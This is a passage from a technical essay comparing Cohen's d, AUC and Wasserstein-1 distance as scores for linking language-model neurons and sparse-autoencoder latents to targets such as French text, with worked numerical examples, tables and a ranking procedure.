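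The sorting shortcut works only because activations of a single feature lie on a line. Points in many dimensions, such as whole hidden states, have no sorted order. For these, Nguyen gives the running time of the traditional exact method as on the order of n³ log n, which is a million times more than n log n when n is 1,000. *Feature Selection via Maximizing Distances between Class Conditional Distributions* (2024) cites the speed of the one-dimensional calculation as a reason to break high-dimensional comparisons into many one-dimensional ones.

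### Software

The usual Python routine for W1 is `scipy.stats.wasserstein_distance`. It takes two lists of activations, which can differ in length and need not be sorted. It applies the CDF definition by sorting all the values together, multiplying each gap between neighbouring values by the difference between the two CDFs over that gap, and adding up the results.

The routine also accepts a weight for every value. In a pooled comparison group, a researcher can use these weights to give nine languages equal influence even if some have more texts than others. The means and variances in Cohen's d must then use the same weights, so that both scores are computed against the same comparison group.

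The Wasserstein-1 distance is easy to miscalculate from histograms because SciPy takes the values and the counts as separate arguments. An example in the SciPy documentation has two distributions over the values 0 and 1, with counts of 3 and 1 in the first and 2 and 2 in the second. The distance is 0.25, because a quarter of the weight has to move by 1. Passing only the counts would compare the samples {3, 1} and {2, 2} and return 1.0 without any error message.

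For large numbers of features, the Python Optimal Transport library's `wasserstein_1d` function processes them in batches. PythonOT's *Source code for ot.lp.solver_1d* shows that the function returns the distance raised to the power p, which is W1 for the default p = 1 but the square of W2 for p = 2.

### Units and signs

W1 is an unsigned distance in the same units as the activations, and Cohen's d is a signed score without units. The table shows what happens to each score in the five-value example when all activations are multiplied by ten or when the two groups are swapped.

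| Score | Calculation | Original | Activations × 10 | Groups swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's d | 2.0 / 1.88 | 1.06 | 1.06 | −1.06 |
| Hedges' g | 1.06 × 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.96 | −0.96 |
| Glass's delta | 2.0 / 0.55 | 3.65 | 3.65 | −0.77 |
| W1 | 10 / 5 | 2.0 | 20.0 | 2.0 |
| Standardized W1 | 2.0 / 1.88 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| AUC | 18 / 25 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

The AUC comes from comparing each of the five French values with each of the five others, counting one point when the French value is larger and half a point for a tie. The French values 2, 4 and 6 are larger in all 15 of their comparisons, which gives 15 points. Each of the two French zeros ties with three zeros and is smaller than two ones, so together they add 3 points, and the AUC is 18/25. Swapping the groups changes the size of Glass's delta as well as its sign, because the difference in means is then divided by the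 other group's standard deviation.

Scale is a particular problem for latents because it can be arbitrary. In the basic SAE design, doubling a latent's encoder weights and bias while halving its decoder vector doubles its activations and its W1 but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Many SAEs prevent this by fixing the length of every decoder vector, but activations can still be on different scales in different layers or models. Raw W1 is therefore a poor way to rank features. It is more useful for comparing one feature's separation across several targets, since the units stay the same.

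### Ways to standardize W1

Dividing W1 by the pooled standard deviation gives a standardized W1 that can be compared with Cohen's d. In the example, the two scores are equal, at 1.06, because no French value is below the value paired with it in the sorted lists. Standardized W1 shares the weaknesses of d's denominator, including dependence on relative group sizes and being undefined when the pooled standard deviation is zero.

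Another option is to divide by the standard deviation of all the texts. This often happens implicitly, when a researcher first rescales each feature to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The overall standard deviation includes the gap between the groups as well as the spread within them, so a wider gap also increases the divisor. With groups of equal size, the result can never exceed 2. In the example it is 1.02, close to the pooled version. But for two groups of equal spread whose means are 4 within-group standard deviations apart, it is 1.79, and for a separation of 8 it is only 1.94. This makes it a poor choice for ranking features that separate the groups well.

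Dividing instead by the range of the activations puts the score between 0 and 1. In the example, this gives 2.0/6, or 0.33. The range depends only on the largest and smallest activations, so a single text with an extreme activation can sharply change the score.

Ramdas and colleagues remove the scale. They replace each value in one sample with the share of the other sample at or below it, then measure the Wasserstein distance between these shares and the uniform distribution on 0 to 1. If the two groups have the same distribution, the shares should be roughly uniform. Like AUC, this version depends only on the order of the activations, not on how far apart they are.

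Their method assumes continuous distributions, so it can't be applied directly to latents. If we compare the example's comparison group with an exact copy of itself, each 0 becomes 0.6 and each 1 becomes 1.0, so the distance from an even spread is 0.26 even though the groups are identical. AUC counts ties as half, so it would correctly give 0.5.

For most purposes, dividing W1 by the pooled standard deviation is the simplest choice, because any difference between the result and d comes only from the numerators. Also reporting the raw W1 and the pooled standard deviation lets others calculate the alternatives that use the same texts and weights.

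### Other uses of the Wasserstein distance in interpretability

Papers about neurons may also use Wasserstein distance for something other than comparing groups of inputs. In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) study "Wasserstein neurons", which earlier work had identified. They record a neuron's values on ordinary text before the nonlinear function, rescale them to mean 0 and variance 1, and compute their Wasserstein distance from a standard normal distribution. The neurons with the highest distances, typically the top 1% in each layer, are the Wasserstein neurons.

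This measure uses one group of inputs and no target. Suppose a neuron is −1 on half of all texts and +1 on the other half. Its distance from the normal distribution is 0.54, whatever the texts are about. The W1 between French and other texts is 2 if all French texts are at +1 and all others at −1, but 0 if each language is split evenly between the two values. A high score on Kong and colleagues' measure therefore shows that a neuron's distribution is far from normal, but not that any particular concept explains it.

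Such neurons can still be important. When Kong and colleagues set the negative values of the top 1% in each layer to zero in three language models, the models became worse at predicting text and much worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. With the neurons closest to a normal distribution, they had to alter between 20% and 50% of each layer, depending on the model, to worsen overall prediction by the same amount, and performance on the grammar tests stayed largely intact. The shape of a neuron's distribution may therefore help researchers find neurons worth investigating before they have a target in mind.

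Wasserstein distance can also measure how far apart two whole features are. In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, Cao, Do and Thai (2026) want to find latents in different layers that have the same meaning. They represent each latent as a weighted cloud of the model's hidden states on the tokens that activate it most strongly. They then place two latents' clouds in a shared space and compute the Wasserstein distance between them. They report that this matched latents across layers more accurately than comparing decoder directions or asking a language model.

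Their method uses a latent's activations as weights and the hidden states as positions. Multiplying all of the activations by ten therefore leaves the distance unchanged, but it would multiply the latent's W1 between French and other text by ten. The hidden states also have many dimensions, so the distance can't be computed by sorting. Two latents for French in neighbouring layers should be close by this measure, even though each would have a large W1 between French and other text.

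## When the two scores agree and when they differ

In the five-value example, Cohen's d and standardized W1 were both 1.06. Because they share a denominator, they can differ only if W1 differs from the gap between the means. A plot of the two groups' CDFs shows when that happens.

### Areas between the two CDFs

Like W1, the difference in means is an area between the CDFs, but one with a sign. To see why, take a French text with activation x and a text in another language with activation y. The difference x − y is the length of the stretch between the two values, positive if the French value is higher and negative if it is lower. Averaged over all pairs of texts, each activation level t contributes the share of French texts above t minus the share of other texts above t. That is F_C(t) − F_T(t), so

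x̄_T − x̄_C = ∫ [F_C(t) − F_T(t)] dt.

Wu starts from the same identity without the signs to prove that W1 is the area between the CDFs.

Let A₊ be the area where the French CDF is the lower of the two, meaning that a larger share of French texts exceeds those activation levels. Let A₋ be the area where it is the higher. Then

x̄_T − x̄_C = A₊ − A₋

W1 = A₊ + A₋

and therefore

W1/s_p − |d| = 2 × min(A₊, A₋) / s_p.

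Standardized W1 is never below the absolute value of d. It exceeds it by twice the smaller area between the CDFs, divided by the pooled standard deviation. The two scores are therefore equal exactly when the smaller area is zero, so that the CDFs may touch but never cross. When the groups are the same size, the difference in means is the average of the signed gaps between sorted pairs, and W1 is the average of the gaps' absolute sizes. W1 therefore exceeds the absolute difference in means only if some gaps are positive and others negative.

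Researchers in other fields already report the two areas separately. In *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores*, Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann (2023) study whether scores such as credit ratings treat two groups of people differently. They split W1 into a positive and a negative part because a score can favour women at some cutoffs and men at others. They also prove that W1 is at least as large as the gap between the group averages.

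Economists use the areas between the cumulative distribution curves to decide whether one distribution is higher than another throughout, a relation they call first-order stochastic dominance. Under strict dominance, the curves never cross. *Almost Dominance* (2023) describes a looser version, which limits the area on the wrong side to a small fraction of the total. *Tests for almost stochastic dominance* (2024) calls this fraction the violation ratio. For a neural feature, readers can calculate the smaller area's share of the total from the two published scores as (1 − |d| / standardized W1) / 2. If standardized W1 is 1.0 and d is 0.8, a tenth of the area is on the wrong side.

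### Latents that fire more often and more strongly on the target

For many latents, the CDFs cannot cross. Suppose a latent fires on a larger share of French texts than of other texts and, among the texts on which it fires, the share above any given activation is at least as high for French. Then the share of all French texts above any given activation is at least as high as the share of all other texts, so A₋ is zero.

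For such a latent, W1 equals the raw difference in means and standardized W1 equals d exactly, so W1 adds no information about shape. Deng and colleagues ranked language latents by the difference in means, and ranking these latents by W1 instead would give the same order. Agreement between d and standardized W1 is not independent confirmation here, because the two are the same number.

The CDFs cross only if the comparison group has the larger share of texts above some activation level. Suppose a latent fires on 60% of French texts with an activation of 4, and on 5% of other texts with an activation of 8. Between 0 and 4, French has the larger share of texts above each level, and the area between the CDFs is 0.55 × 4 = 2.2. Between 4 and 8, the other texts have the larger share, and the area is 0.05 × 4 = 0.2. W1 is the sum of the two areas, 2.4, and the difference in means is the first minus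 the second, 2.0. With groups of equal size, standardized W1 is 1.29 and d is 1.08.

An excess like this can reveal inputs outside the target that activate the feature more strongly than the target does. For example, the "cat" latent responded more strongly to "Copycat killer" than to sentences about cats.

Becker and colleagues' results suggest that crossings may matter little when groups differ clearly. They trained three models to predict high incomes from a dataset of 32,561 people, then compared women's scores with men's, separately for high and low earners. In all six comparisons, the whole area between the curves was on one side after rounding, so W1 was practically the same as the difference in means.

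A credit model with sex removed from its inputs gave a more even split in a dataset of 1,000 borrowers. Among bad credit risks, 62% of the area between the two groups' CDFs was where one group's CDF was higher, and 38% was where the other's was. This made the Wasserstein-1 distance about four times the gap in average rank. But the distance was only 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, and was far from statistically significant. Two samples from the same population tend to have CDFs that cross, so a crossing is not in itself evidence of a real difference in shape. There appears to be no published tally of these splits for neural features.

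### Equal means with different distributions

Suppose a feature is 0 on four French texts, 10 on a fifth, and 2 on each of five non-French texts. Both groups have a mean of 2, so d is 0. The area between their CDFs is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 below 2 and 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 above 2. These areas cancel in the difference in means, but W1 is their sum, 3.2, or 1.01 when standardized.

The AUC is 0.2, because the French value is higher in only 5 of the 25 possible comparisons. A random French text therefore usually has a lower activation than a random text from the other group, even though a French text has the highest activation. All three scores are correct. The mean balances one large difference against four small ones, AUC counts how often each group is higher, and W1 adds up distances regardless of direction.

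Giving W1 the sign of the difference in means, as *CLIP-QDA* does, would not work well here because a small change in one activation could flip the sign. Raising the highest French activation from 9.9 to 10.1 would change the signed score from about −3.2 to about +3.2.

*ThreadBench* (2026), which tests how realistically AI systems simulate online discussions, reports W1 alongside a rank-based score, the absolute value of Cliff's delta. That score equals |2 × AUC − 1|, or 0.6 for these ten texts. Like W1, it does not show which group has higher values.

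The relation between W1 and the difference in means has a counterpart for AUC. Becker and colleagues compute W1 from ranks instead of raw values and prove that it is at least |AUC − 0.5|, with equality if the CDFs do not cross. In this example, with linear interpolation for ties, the rank-based distance is 0.34 and |AUC − 0.5| is 0.30. The crossing has much less effect than it does for raw activations, because ranks do not reflect how far the 10 is above the other values.

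W1 can also detect a difference between groups whose means and variances are both equal. *VeriX-Anon* (2026), which describes a system for checking whether a cloud provider has anonymised data as agreed, gives this as one reason to use W1 instead of a difference in means. *Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances* (Resin, Wolffram and colleagues, 2024) includes an example of two such groups. In one group, half of the values are spread evenly between 0 and 4 and half evenly between 4 and 6. In the other, half are spread evenly between 1 and 3 and half evenly between 3 and 7.

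These two distributions are mirror images, each with a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1.76. Cohen's d is 0 and the AUC is 0.51, but W1 is 0.5. Standardized W1 is only 0.28, so a difference of this sort can be real but small compared with the spread within each group.

### Two normal distributions

Many projections are roughly normal within each group, and for normal distributions W1 has an exact formula. At any given percentile, a normal distribution's value is its mean plus some number z of standard deviations, where z is the same for both groups. The gap between the groups at that percentile is therefore (μ_T − μ_C) + (σ_T − σ_C)z. W1 is the average absolute size of this gap when z follows a standard normal distribution. Resin and colleagues give the result as

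W1 = m[2Φ(m/s) − 1] + 2sφ(m/s),

where m is the absolute difference between the means, s is the absolute difference between the standard deviations, and φ and Φ are the density and CDF of the standard normal distribution.

If the standard deviations are equal, W1 is m and standardized W1 equals |d|. If the means are equal, d is 0 and W1 is s√(2/π), or about 0.80s. The table shows cases between these two for groups of equal size with standard deviations of 2 and 1.

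| Difference in means | W1 | Cohen's d | Standardized W1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 1.17 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 2.02 | 1.26 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 1.90 | 1.90 |

The CDFs of two normal distributions with unequal spreads always cross once, so standardized W1 is always larger than |d|. As the means move apart, the crossing moves into the tails, where there is little area between the CDFs. Once the difference in means is at least twice the difference in standard deviations, standardized W1 exceeds |d| by less than 1%.

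When the means are equal, the standard deviations must differ considerably to produce a high standardized W1. For groups of equal size, standard deviations of 1.1 and 1 give a score of 0.08, and 1.5 and 1 give 0.31. The score cannot exceed 1.13 however much the standard deviations differ. Since the formula uses only the means and standard deviations, W1 adds almost nothing for a nearly normal projection when a researcher already reports them.

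The last row of the table also shows that the two scores can agree even when the groups' distributions have different shapes. One group is twice as spread out as the other, but W1 exceeds the difference in means by less than 0.001, because the excess depends only on how much the CDFs cross.

Resin and colleagues split W1 another way, into a shift part and a dispersion part. They compare the two groups' middle 50% ranges, and do the same for every other percentage. Differences in the widths of these ranges count as dispersion, and the rest of W1 counts as shift. For two normal distributions, the dispersion part is always 0.80s. In the last row, it contributes 0.80 to the total of 3.00, so this split shows the difference in spread that comparing standardized W1 with d would miss.

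The CDFs of distributions with several peaks can cross more than once. For example, a projection might have one peak for formal French and another for informal French. *Non-negativity and zero isolation for generalized mixtures of densities* (2023) gives a method for finding every crossing between two mixtures of normal distributions. Once the crossings are known, W1 is a simple sum over the intervals between them, because the difference between the CDFs doesn't change sign within an interval.

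### Outliers

In the five-value example, the French activations were 0, 0, 2, 4 and 6, and the others were 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The table shows the effect of changing the 6 to 60. It includes W2, which squares the distances, for comparison.

| Score | Highest activation 6 | Highest activation 60 |
|---|---|---|
| W1 | 2.0 | 12.8 |
| W2 | 2.8 | 26.4 |
| Cohen's d | 1.06 | 0.69 |
| Standardized W1 | 1.06 | 0.69 |
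| AUC | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Raising one text's value from 6 to 60 makes W1 more than six times as large but reduces d by about a third. Cohen's d falls because the outlier increases the pooled standard deviation proportionally more than it increases the difference in means. Standardized W1 falls with it, because the CDFs still do not cross and W1 therefore still equals the absolute difference in means. AUC does not change, because 60 is higher than the same values in the other group that 6 was.

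As the outlier grows, d approaches √(2/n), where n is the number of texts in each group, whatever the other activations are. That limit is 0.63 for five texts and 0.1 for 200. In large groups, a single extreme activation could therefore give a low d to a feature that separates the groups well. *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to measures of data quality in medical AI, warns that extreme values can heavily influence d in small samples.

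Even with 200 texts per group, a smaller outlier can change d much more than it changes raw W1. Suppose both groups have a standard deviation of 1 and their means are 2 apart, so d is 2.0. If one French activation changes from the group's mean to 18 units above it, d falls to 1.55, while the difference in means and W1 both rise only from 2.00 to 2.09.

Some papers nevertheless describe W1 as robust. *Feature Selection via Maximizing Distances between Class Conditional Distributions* lists robustness among the advantages of W1 for choosing features, arguing that small perturbations of the data barely affect it. The supporting inequality is correct, since if noise changes the French distribution, the W1 between French and other texts changes by at most the W1 between the original and noisy French distributions.

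But that limit is high when the perturbation is large. Moving one of five values by 54 gives a limit of 54/5, or 10.8, which is exactly how much W1 rose in the example. According to the paper itself, Wasserstein distances are sensitive to outliers.

*Robust Wasserstein barycenter* (2026) repeats a narrower claim, that W1 is more robust than W2. The example is consistent with this, since W2 became more than nine times as large. But W1 has no upper limit either. *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026) shows this with a simple case where a share ε of the values moves a distance D from the rest and the Wasserstein distance is εD. If 5% of activations are 100 units too high, they can add 5 to W1. *Robust Optimal Transport with Applications in Generative Modeling and Domain Adaptation* (2020) also reports that outliers making up 5% of the data can greatly change an estimated distance.

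Statisticians have developed versions of the Wasserstein distance that limit the effect of outliers. Nietert, Cummings and Goldfeld (2021), in *Outlier-Robust Optimal Transport*, allow a fixed share of each distribution to be removed before the comparison. Another approach caps the distance counted for moving any one value. *Inference via robust optimal transportation* (2023) finds that with this cap, as a single outlier becomes more extreme, its influence grows at first and then stays constant.

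With a cap of 10, the distance in the example is 2.0 when the highest activation is 6 and 2.8 when it is 60 or 600. Matching the sorted lists in order no longer guarantees the smallest distance, and with an outlier of 60 or 600 it would give 3.0. Moving the outlier to a 0 instead of a 1 adds nothing to the total, because both moves reach the cap, and it leaves a 1 for the 2, which would otherwise have to move to a 0.

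Limiting outliers can also remove the signal. Goldberg and colleagues found that the clearest evidence of a concept is often in the highest activations. An activation of 60 might come from a special token that the researcher forgot to exclude, or from the only French text that contains what the feature responds to. The scores can't distinguish these cases, so someone has to read the text.

### Rare but precise latents

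Cohen's d and W1 can both give a low score to a useful latent. Suppose a rare latent fires on 10% of French texts and 0.1% of other texts, while a common latent fires on 90% of French texts and 50% of others. Both have an activation of 1 whenever they fire, and the two groups of texts are the same size.

| Measure | Rare latent | Common latent |
|---|---|---|
| W1 | 0.099 | 0.40 |
| Cohen's d and standardized W1 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
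| AUC | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Firing rate on French divided by rate on other texts | 100 | 1.8 |
| Share of firings on French, if half of texts are French | 99% | 64% |
| Share of firings on French, if 1% of texts are French | 50% | 1.8% |

W1, d and AUC are all higher for the common latent than for the rare one. But if half of all texts are French, a text on which the rare latent fires is almost certainly French, while more than a third of the texts on which the common latent fires are not. The contrast is greater when French is uncommon, as in a mostly English collection, but the separation scores stay the same because they compare the two groups without considering how common each one is.

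The rare latent's d is low because it doesn't fire on most French texts. If a latent fires on a share p of the target group, and the groups are the same size, its d cannot exceed √(2p/(1 − p)), even if it never fires on the comparison group. For p = 0.1, the maximum is 0.47, so the rare latent's d is close to the highest it could be. A latent must fire on at least 24% of target texts to reach 0.8, which is "large" by Cohen's convention, and one that fires on 1% can reach only 0.14. Ranking latents by d therefore favours those that fire on much of the target group over those that fire on only a narrow part of it.

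*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* repeated its ranking with AUC and with ratios of firing rates, and reports that the results were qualitatively consistent with those for Cohen's d. The choice of score may matter little when the same latents fire both often and selectively. But the scores can disagree, as in the table, where the ratio of firing rates reverses the order given by d.

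The rare latent might respond reliably to a narrower concept, such as French recipes, or it might respond to French in general but miss 90% of it. Nearly all the texts on which it fires would be French in either case, so its high precision doesn't distinguish the two. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, use language models to write new texts similar to those that activate a feature, then measure how often the feature fires on them. If the rare latent fired on nearly all new French recipes, its low d for French would mostly be due to choosing too broad a target.

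### Differences in rate and in location

Two latents can have the same W1 but different values of Cohen's d if one differs between groups in how often it fires and the other in how strongly. Suppose a latent has an activation of 5 whenever it fires, and fires on 60% of French texts and 20% of others. Its W1 is 0.4 × 5, or 2, and its d is 0.89. A second latent fires on every text, and its activations average 5 on French texts and 3 on others, with the same shape of distribution in both groups. Its W1 is also 2, but its d depends on the spread of the activations, and is 2.0 if their standard deviation is 1 in each group.

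*On the Information Processing of One-Dimensional Wasserstein Distances with Finite Samples* (Jang, Won and colleagues, 2025) mathematically analyses a related mixture of differences in rate and location. It compares two sequences of random events, such as the electrical spikes of a nerve cell, and treats the event times as the values. Rate means how densely the values are packed, not how often a latent fires. Location means where the values lie on the line, so adding a constant to all of them changes it.

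For N events in each sequence, with average rates λ₁ and λ₂ and λ₁ the smaller, W1 is approximately

(N + 1)/2 × (1/λ₁ − 1/λ₂)

when N is large. W1 therefore depends on rates even if neither sequence has been shifted. Jang and colleagues also prove that the expected distance is smallest when the rates are equal, provided their harmonic mean is fixed. Without that condition, the result can fail in small samples. The expected gap between the first events of two sequences is 1.0 if both rates are 1, but only 0.83 if the rates are 1 and 2, because a higher rate brings the events closer to zero.

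When one sequence is also shifted by Δ, the expected gap combines both effects. If the sequence with rate λ₁ is shifted later, the expected gap between the first events is

e^(−λ₂Δ)G + Δ + (1 − e^(−λ₂Δ))(1/λ₁ − 1/λ₂),

where G is the expected gap without a shift. As Δ increases, the first term disappears and the shift dominates. With rates of 1 and 2 and a shift of 1, the expected gap is about 1.5. With rates of 0.55 and 2 and no shift, it is also about 1.5, so the distance alone cannot reveal which change produced it.

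Measuring transport costs separately at different ranks can help distinguish a difference in rate from a shift. In a synthetic test, Jang and colleagues divided each pair of samples into ten equal parts by rank, computed the transport cost within each part, and trained a small neural network to recover the differences from these ten costs. The costs explained about 82% of the variation in each of two rate differences and 99% of the variation in the shift. Ten values based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares how much of each sample falls in the same bin, explained 64% to 70%. This is evidence for keeping the gaps at different percentiles, since the network used ten costs rather than a single W1.

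## Assigning features to targets and using W1 as a check

Raw W1 depends on the scale of a feature's activations, so a researcher has to standardize it to rank features for one target, such as French. Standardizing isn't necessary when choosing among targets for one feature.

### Ranking features for one target

The table lists four features, each scored on French texts and on texts in other languages. For features A, B and C, the CDFs of the two groups do not cross. Feature D is the earlier example with equal means, which is 0 on four French texts, 10 on a fifth and 2 on every non-French text.

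| Feature | Difference in means | Pooled standard deviation | Raw W1 | Cohen's d | Standardized W1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 80 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| D | 0 | 3.16 | 3.2 | 0 | 1.01 |

Feature A has by far the highest raw W1 because its activations are large, although its two groups overlap heavily. Feature C separates the groups best and has the lowest raw W1. Standardizing W1 puts C first and A last.

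*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) appears to be the closest published work to a test of W1 for choosing neurons. It looks for neurons linked to any of seven languages in Llama-3.1-8B and SmolLM3-3B. For each neuron, it measures how much the activation distributions of every pair of languages overlap, from 0 to 1, and keeps the neurons on which one language or a small group of languages overlaps little with the rest. Replacing the overlap with the Jensen–Shannon, Hellinger or Kolmogorov–Smirnov measure, none of which depends on the scale of the activations, gave almost the same set of neurons.

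Raw W1 selected a different set of neurons, as did the energy distance, another measure that depends on units. This fits the concern that activation scale affects rankings by raw W1, although a different set is not necessarily worse. The result is weak evidence about standardized W1, which has no units.

"Standardized" can also mean scaled relative to other latents. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, looked for latents behind the stock vocabulary that small chat models use when answering introspective questions. They compared answers containing that vocabulary with introspective answers lacking it, and with answers to practical requests such as recipes. For each comparison, they calculated every latent's difference in means, subtracted the average difference across all latents, and divided by the standard deviation of those differences.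 A latent's score was the average of its two results.

This standardization makes the two comparisons count about equally, but it does not correct for the scale of individual latents. Within each comparison, it divides every latent's difference by the same number, so the latents stay in the same order as for raw differences. In Qwen3-1.7B, the latent with the largest raw difference from the practical answers, 31.55, ranked only 15th overall. The top-ranked latent had a difference of 11.87 from the practical answers, so its higher rank must have come from the other comparison.

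Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used raw differences when testing whether their result could be due to chance. With shuffled labels, the spread across latents was mostly noise, and dividing by it inflated the scores. This is a reason not to divide by that spread in such a test, but it doesn't rule out Cohen's d, which divides by the spread of one feature's activations within the groups.

### Choosing a target for one feature

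Assigning a feature to the target with the highest score can give different results for Cohen's d and raw W1, because the denominator of d changes with the target. Suppose a projection averages 10 on French with a standard deviation of 4, 6 on Spanish with a standard deviation of 1, and 0 on English with a standard deviation of 1. Compared with an equal number of English texts, French has the higher W1 (10, against 6 for Spanish), but Spanish has the higher d (6.0, against 3.4 for French).

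Both answers are defensible, because French texts shift the activation further from its level on English, while Spanish texts shift it more consistently. If the activations are normally distributed, about 60% of French texts have activations above 9, compared with about 0.1% of Spanish texts, so someone who reads the most strongly activating texts would label the feature "French". Comparing French directly with Spanish gives a d of 1.4, so the feature only partly separates them. "French and Spanish, stronger on French" describes the feature better than either label alone.

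The best-scoring target may also be only the best of a poor set of candidates. *ConceptTracer* (2026), an interactive tool for exploring neural representations, partly addresses this problem by measuring selectivity, which is a neuron's association score for one concept divided by its total across all concepts. Doing the same with W1 in the example gives French 10/16, or 62.5%. Without Spanish as a candidate, French would get 100%, although the feature would be no more specific to French. *ConceptTracer* notes that smaller sets of concepts tend to give higher selectivity. A researcher should therefore report the list of candidates and the runner-up's score.

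A feature can belong to more than one target. For each neuron, *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* splits the seven languages into two clusters, choosing the split that minimizes the largest overlap between any two languages in different clusters. If that overlap is below a cutoff, the paper assigns the neuron to every language in the smaller cluster, and otherwise to none.

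In Llama-3.1-8B, 93.3% of the neurons linked to Chinese were also linked to at least one other language, and 57.6% were linked to exactly Chinese and Japanese. Replacing the activations of the 232 Chinese–Japanese neurons raised the model's loss on Chinese Wikipedia text by 1.24, compared with 0.01 for the Chinese-only neurons. The percentages imply that there were only about 27 Chinese-only neurons, which probably explains part of the difference. Even so, a method that allowed only one language per neuron would have had to discard or mislabel most of the neurons that matter for Chinese.

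### The sign of the difference

Suppose one latent is 5 on every English text and 0 on every French text, and another is 0 on English and 5 on French. Both have a W1 of 5 between French and English. Ranking by W1 alone would put both at the top of the list for French, even though the first never fires on French. Giving W1 the sign of the French mean minus the English mean changes the first latent's score to -5 and leaves the second's at 5.

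Dropping the sign of d causes the same problem. *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) compares neurons' activations on original and AI-generated prose, ranks the neurons by the absolute value of d, and keeps the top 500. This is a reasonable way to find neurons that distinguish the two kinds of writing, but the list can include neurons that are more active on either kind, and readers need the sign to tell them apart.

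If a feature can be negative, the sign of the difference is not always enough to assign it to a target. For example, if a neuron's average falls from −1 on other texts to −8 on French, the difference is negative, but the neuron may be responding strongly to French. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), which studies models trained on protein sequences, adjusts for this by scoring a neuron by AUC if its activations are mostly positive and by 1 − AUC if they are mostly negative. It then assigns the neuron to the concept with the highest score. A higher score means the concept moves the neuron further in its usual direction. The same rule can set the sign of W1. The rule works less well for a neuron with many strong values of both signs, which is better treated as two features.

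Negative activations can matter. Methods that count how often a neuron's activation is positive treat all negative values as inactive, and two such methods found no English neurons in Llama-3.1-8B whose removal measurably harmed the model's English. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* used the whole range of activations and found English neurons whose replacement with other activation values raised the loss on English Wikipedia text by 1.47. Some of these neurons distinguish English by their negative values.

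### Unequal group sizes

Comparing one target with everything else usually makes the target group much smaller than the comparison group, and d depends on the groups' relative sizes. In the five-value example, the variance was 6.8 on French texts and 0.3 on the others, and the difference in means was 2.0. The table shows how d changes in large samples as French becomes rarer.

| French share of all texts | Pooled variance | Cohen's d | Raw W1 |
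|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.55 | 1.06 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 2.05 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 0.365 | 3.31 | 2.0 |

As the French share falls, the pooled variance approaches the variance of the comparison group, and d approaches Glass's delta, which is 3.65 here. Standardized W1 equals d in every row because both measures have the same denominator and the CDFs do not cross.

The change can affect how features rank. Suppose another feature has a difference in means of 1.5 and a variance of 1 in both groups, so its d is 1.5 whatever the group sizes. It ranks above the five-value feature when half the texts are French, but not when 10% are.

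Group size can also affect which target a feature gets. Suppose the five-value feature responds identically to French and Welsh, and the researcher compares each language with the same large set of English texts. If French makes up 10% of its comparison and Welsh makes up 1%, d is 2.05 for French and 3.31 for Welsh. A researcher using d would assign the feature to Welsh only because there are fewer Welsh texts. Raw W1 gives a tie, as does a version of d that averages the two variances with equal weight. In real samples, raw W1 has a different, smaller bias, because chance differences tend to be larger when a group is small.

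A small group also makes the estimated standard deviation less reliable. *Attributing Cohen's d* (2026) reports this problem in medical data. It estimates how training examples affect a model's ability to distinguish patients from other people by their predicted age. Aiming for a higher d worked better than aiming for a larger difference in means when there were 1,000 cases per group, but the difference in means worked better for diseases with 404 and 84 cases, where noise dominated the estimated standard deviation. The advantages were small, at most 0.079 in d, and the task was not feature selection, but the same noise affects d for features. When a researcher ranks thousands of latents on a few dozen texts, some will rank high because their spread in that sample happens to be unusually small.

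### The meaning of agreement between d and W1

Finding that d and W1 rank features in a similar order falls well short of confirming that the features are linked to the target, because the two scores use the same activations and often the same arithmetic.

When the CDFs do not cross, d and raw W1 differ only in sign and in the division by the pooled standard deviation, so comparing their rankings mainly tests whether that division changes the order. Features A, B and C rank in opposite orders under the two scores, but the shapes of their distributions do not cause the disagreement.

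Comparing d with standardized W1 shows only whether the CDFs cross. If they don't, the two scores would match in size even if the latent were responding to the topic of the French texts rather than to the language. New texts or a different comparison group would test that possibility better.

Standardized W1 is never below |d|, so some combined cutoffs are also redundant. Requiring both measures to exceed 1.0 selects the same features as requiring only |d| to exceed 1.0, and requiring at least one to exceed 1.0 selects the same features as using standardized W1 alone.

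A cutoff on d can remove neurons that were selected on raw size because of an outlier, but only if neurons must pass both criteria. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) looks for neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless requests. It adds a cutoff of d > 1.0 because a difference in means could come from one harmful request with an extreme activation. Such neurons fail the cutoff, since a single extreme outlier in a large group keeps d well below 1.0. However, the final set includes every neuron that passes either the magnitude criterion or the cutoff on d, so a neuron that passes on magnitude because of an outlier stays in. Keeping only neurons that pass both would remove it, but would also remove reliable neurons with small activations.

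### A procedure for the check

W1 is still useful for finding features whose distributions d describes badly. The following steps use it for that purpose.

1. Calculate the difference in means, the pooled standard deviation, d, raw W1 and standardized W1 for every feature, using the same texts and weights. Set aside features whose pooled standard deviation is zero and examine their means directly.
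2. Calculate the rank correlation between |d| and each version of W1. For features A to D, it is −0.8 with raw W1 and 0.8 with standardized W1, so most of the disagreement comes from scale. With thousands of latents, repeat the calculation on those with at least a moderate score, because the order of the rest is mostly noise.
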